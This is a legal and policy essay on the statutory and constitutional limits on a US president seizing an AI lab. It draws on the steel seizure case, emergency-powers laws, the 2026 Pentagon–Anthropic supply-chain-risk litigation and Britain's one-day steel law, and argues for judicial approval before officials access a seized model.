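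Truman returned the mills immediately, and the steelworkers struck for 53 days. The strike caused shortages but didn't cripple the war effort, although officials had sworn that any stoppage would endanger it at once. A president who wanted to seize an AI lab would probably make a similar claim, and might support it with secret evidence that judges would find harder to test.

The decision didn't forbid every emergency seizure. The six justices in the majority each wrote an opinion, and they disagreed about how much a president may do alone. Justice Tom Clark thought a president could act in a grave emergency if Congress had set no procedure for it. Frankfurter left open whether a president could seize a business for a short, fixed period if the seizure ended automatically unless Congress approved it. A president's lawyers might well design the seizure of an AI lab to stay within those limits.

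### Jackson's three categories applied to an AI lab

Justice Robert Jackson's opinion has had the most influence on later courts. He argued that a president's power depends on Congress and is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". A president who defies Congress has the least power, and can rely only on powers that Congress has no right to limit.

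Suppose a president announces that foreign spies are about to steal an AGI, and sends officials to take over the lab that built it. If Congress had passed a law allowing the government to run a lab for 60 days in such an emergency, the courts would probably accept the takeover. The lab could still demand payment, or argue that the situation was not an emergency as the law defined it. The president would need a new law to keep control of the lab after 60 days.

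If Congress had said nothing about seizing AI labs, it would be hard to predict whether a court would uphold a seizure. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court let the president suspend American companies' claims against Iran without explicit authority, partly because Congress had long tolerated similar settlements. Congress has no history of tolerating seizures of AI labs. A week-long takeover to protect a model's weights from theft would be easier to defend than a year-long takeover in which the government used the model for its own purposes.

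A president would almost certainly lose in court if Congress had considered granting the same power and refused, as it did before the steel case. The president's position would be nearly as weak if Congress had set up a different procedure, such as an order to suspend training, and the president ignored it.

### What present laws allow

The Defense Production Act lets the president make a company accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. A president could probably use it to give the military first access to a lab's models or computers. But the rules let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a customer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. A lab could argue that a version of its model without the usual safeguards is a product it doesn't supply. Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, and most of the Act's other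 provisions will also expire unless Congress keeps renewing them.

A little-used part of the 1948 law on military conscription lets the president take over a company's plant and run it, paying fair compensation, if the company refuses an order for articles or materials that Congress has authorised for the armed forces alone. Congress had factories in mind, but if judges accepted that a model is an "article" and a data centre is a "plant", a president could place an order that a lab was sure to refuse and then lawfully seize its computers. The law already existed when Truman seized the steel mills, but his lawyers admitted that the steel dispute didn't meet its conditions.

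Emergency economic powers are a weaker basis for a takeover. Under a 1977 law, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can freeze or regulate property in which foreigners have an interest. The law allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only from foreigners involved. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the law's power to "regulate" imports doesn't include imposing tariffs. Judges who read the law that narrowly would be unlikely to let a president use it to take over an American company. The president could still freeze a foreign investor's shares in a lab.

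The government can also order inventors to keep a patent application secret if publishing it would harm national security. These orders can last for years, and inventors can claim compensation. But a lab that keeps its weights and training methods as trade secrets doesn't have to apply for a patent, so this law would give the government little control over it.

The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. Buying all of Anthropic at its listing value would cost about $2 trillion, more than a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year. A temporary takeover would cost less, roughly what Anthropic could have earned from its property in that time. Justice William Douglas argued in the steel case that only Congress can raise the money, so only Congress can make a seizure lawful.

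Most of these laws let the government direct what a company does without taking ownership of it. This protects a steel company's owners fairly well, because the government gets the steel it orders and the owners keep the mill. But if the government ordered an AI lab to hand over a copy of its model's weights, and could run them on its own computers, it would have most of what the lab's owners have without owning any of the company.

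Under current law, a president's seizure of an AI lab would therefore fall somewhere between Jackson's second and third categories, unless the 1948 law applies. Congress has never voted on seizing AI labs, but has repeatedly attached conditions to seizures and let one broad power lapse. A long takeover on the president's own authority would probably be unlawful. A very short one might survive, if only because it would end before the Supreme Court ruled.

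### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government came closest to using the Defense Production Act against an AI lab's wishes in February 2026. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon had told Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree.

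He threatened Anthropic with two opposite penalties, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). He might designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would treat its models as too dangerous to use, or declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to believe he sincerely held both views of the same product.

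Anthropic refused, and Hegseth chose the designation. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, though the Pentagon and some others had six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, sent Anthropic a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

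The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in San Francisco | Blocks the bans and the first designation while the case continues |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Refuses to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | District court in San Francisco | Gives Anthropic final judgment on most of its claims and cancels the first designation |
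| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Upholds the second designation by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. She delayed her March order for a week to let the government appeal (Gold and Cole, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's effort to 'punish' Anthropic*). Her August judgment also found that the company should have had a hearing and that Hegseth had misused a law against sabotage. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) notes that the Pentagon may still lawfully choose another supplier.

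The judges in Washington gave the government more latitude. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that in April they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military buys AI during a conflict. In September the majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that this ruling lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work, but doesn't ban Claude from the whole federal government.

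Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. She seems right that a supplier that openly states its terms is very different from a saboteur. The majority replied that the military needs to know what a model will do, whatever its maker's motives.

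In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a crucial supplier can't reserve control over lawful military uses. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The Pentagon could have met its need for certainty by buying from another supplier, so the wider ban on contractors is harder to justify.

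On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

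The journalist Kevin Roose worried that the dispute was "an early dress rehearsal" for nationalisation, Futurism reported. But the government pushed Anthropic away instead, so no court decided whether it could have forced the company to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms.

The evidence in the San Francisco case also shows that a lab keeps little control over a model it has delivered. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, and can't change the model or shut it down. Its bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. If officials had ignored them, the model might have refused some requests, but the company might never have known. This weakens the argument that a president would have to persuade or seize a company before misusing its AGI. Once the government had a working copy, the lab's main leverage would be its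 ability to withhold the next model.

### Britain's one-day steel law

The British government got Parliament's authority before it took control of a steel plant. In April 2025, British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, was preparing to close the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, which were running short of raw materials and could be ruined if they cooled down. Parliament returned from its Easter break on Saturday 12 April and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act, which became law the same day.

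The Act lets ministers order a steel company to keep its equipment running, and take control of the plant if the company doesn't. Managers who disobey can go to prison. Jingye remained the owner when ministers used these powers, so the Act separated control from ownership much as Wilson's railway law had.

Congress can also act quickly in an emergency. In 2022, it passed a law to prevent a national rail strike, and President Biden signed it four days after requesting it. But Members of Parliament had only hours to examine the steel bill, and they passed it without an expiry date. If a frightened Congress wrote a similar law for AI labs in a day, it could give a president lasting control of an AGI that every court would be bound to respect. It would be safer for Congress to pass a law with strict time limits before any emergency.

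### Whether a court would be too late

Truman held the steel mills for 55 days. A president who held an AGI for that long could copy the weights, retrain the model to obey the White House, and use it to watch opponents or plan the legal defence of the seizure. A court could order the model returned to its owners, as with a steel mill, but it couldn't be sure that officials had kept no copy.

Many cases also take much longer. The tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in February 2026 had been in force for about a year, even though lower courts had ruled against them. Montgomery Ward never got a final answer from the courts. Anthropic won its first court order 27 days after Trump's ban, but its challenge to the second designation was still unresolved nearly nine months after Hegseth signed it.

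Defenders of the courts can reply that judges move faster when more is at stake. The Supreme Court decided the steel case 30 days after agreeing to hear it. Truman commanded the army and thought the ruling was wrong, but he obeyed it at once. This is good evidence that a president can accept losing a national security case.

But Truman could not have used the steel mills to help him defy the court. To keep them, he would have needed the cooperation of officials, soldiers and company managers, and Congress could have impeached him. An AGI could do some of those people's work and help a president manage the rest of them. The steel case is therefore better evidence of how quickly judges can act than of whether a president with an AGI would obey them.

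The best time for a court to intervene is before the government can use the system. Congress could let a president freeze a lab immediately by stopping training and preventing anyone from moving the weights, but require a judge's approval before officials copy, instruct or retrain the model. American surveillance law sets a precedent by letting the government begin urgent wiretaps of suspected foreign agents, provided it applies to a special court within seven days. An AI law would need to require the judge's approval before access, because seven days would be enough to copy everything.

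The judge would still depend heavily on the government's account of the danger and need independent experts with access to the lab. The law would also have to let the model's routine services continue during the freeze. If the judge refused the takeover, the lab would lose a few days of training and could claim compensation, but no official would have a copy of its AGI.
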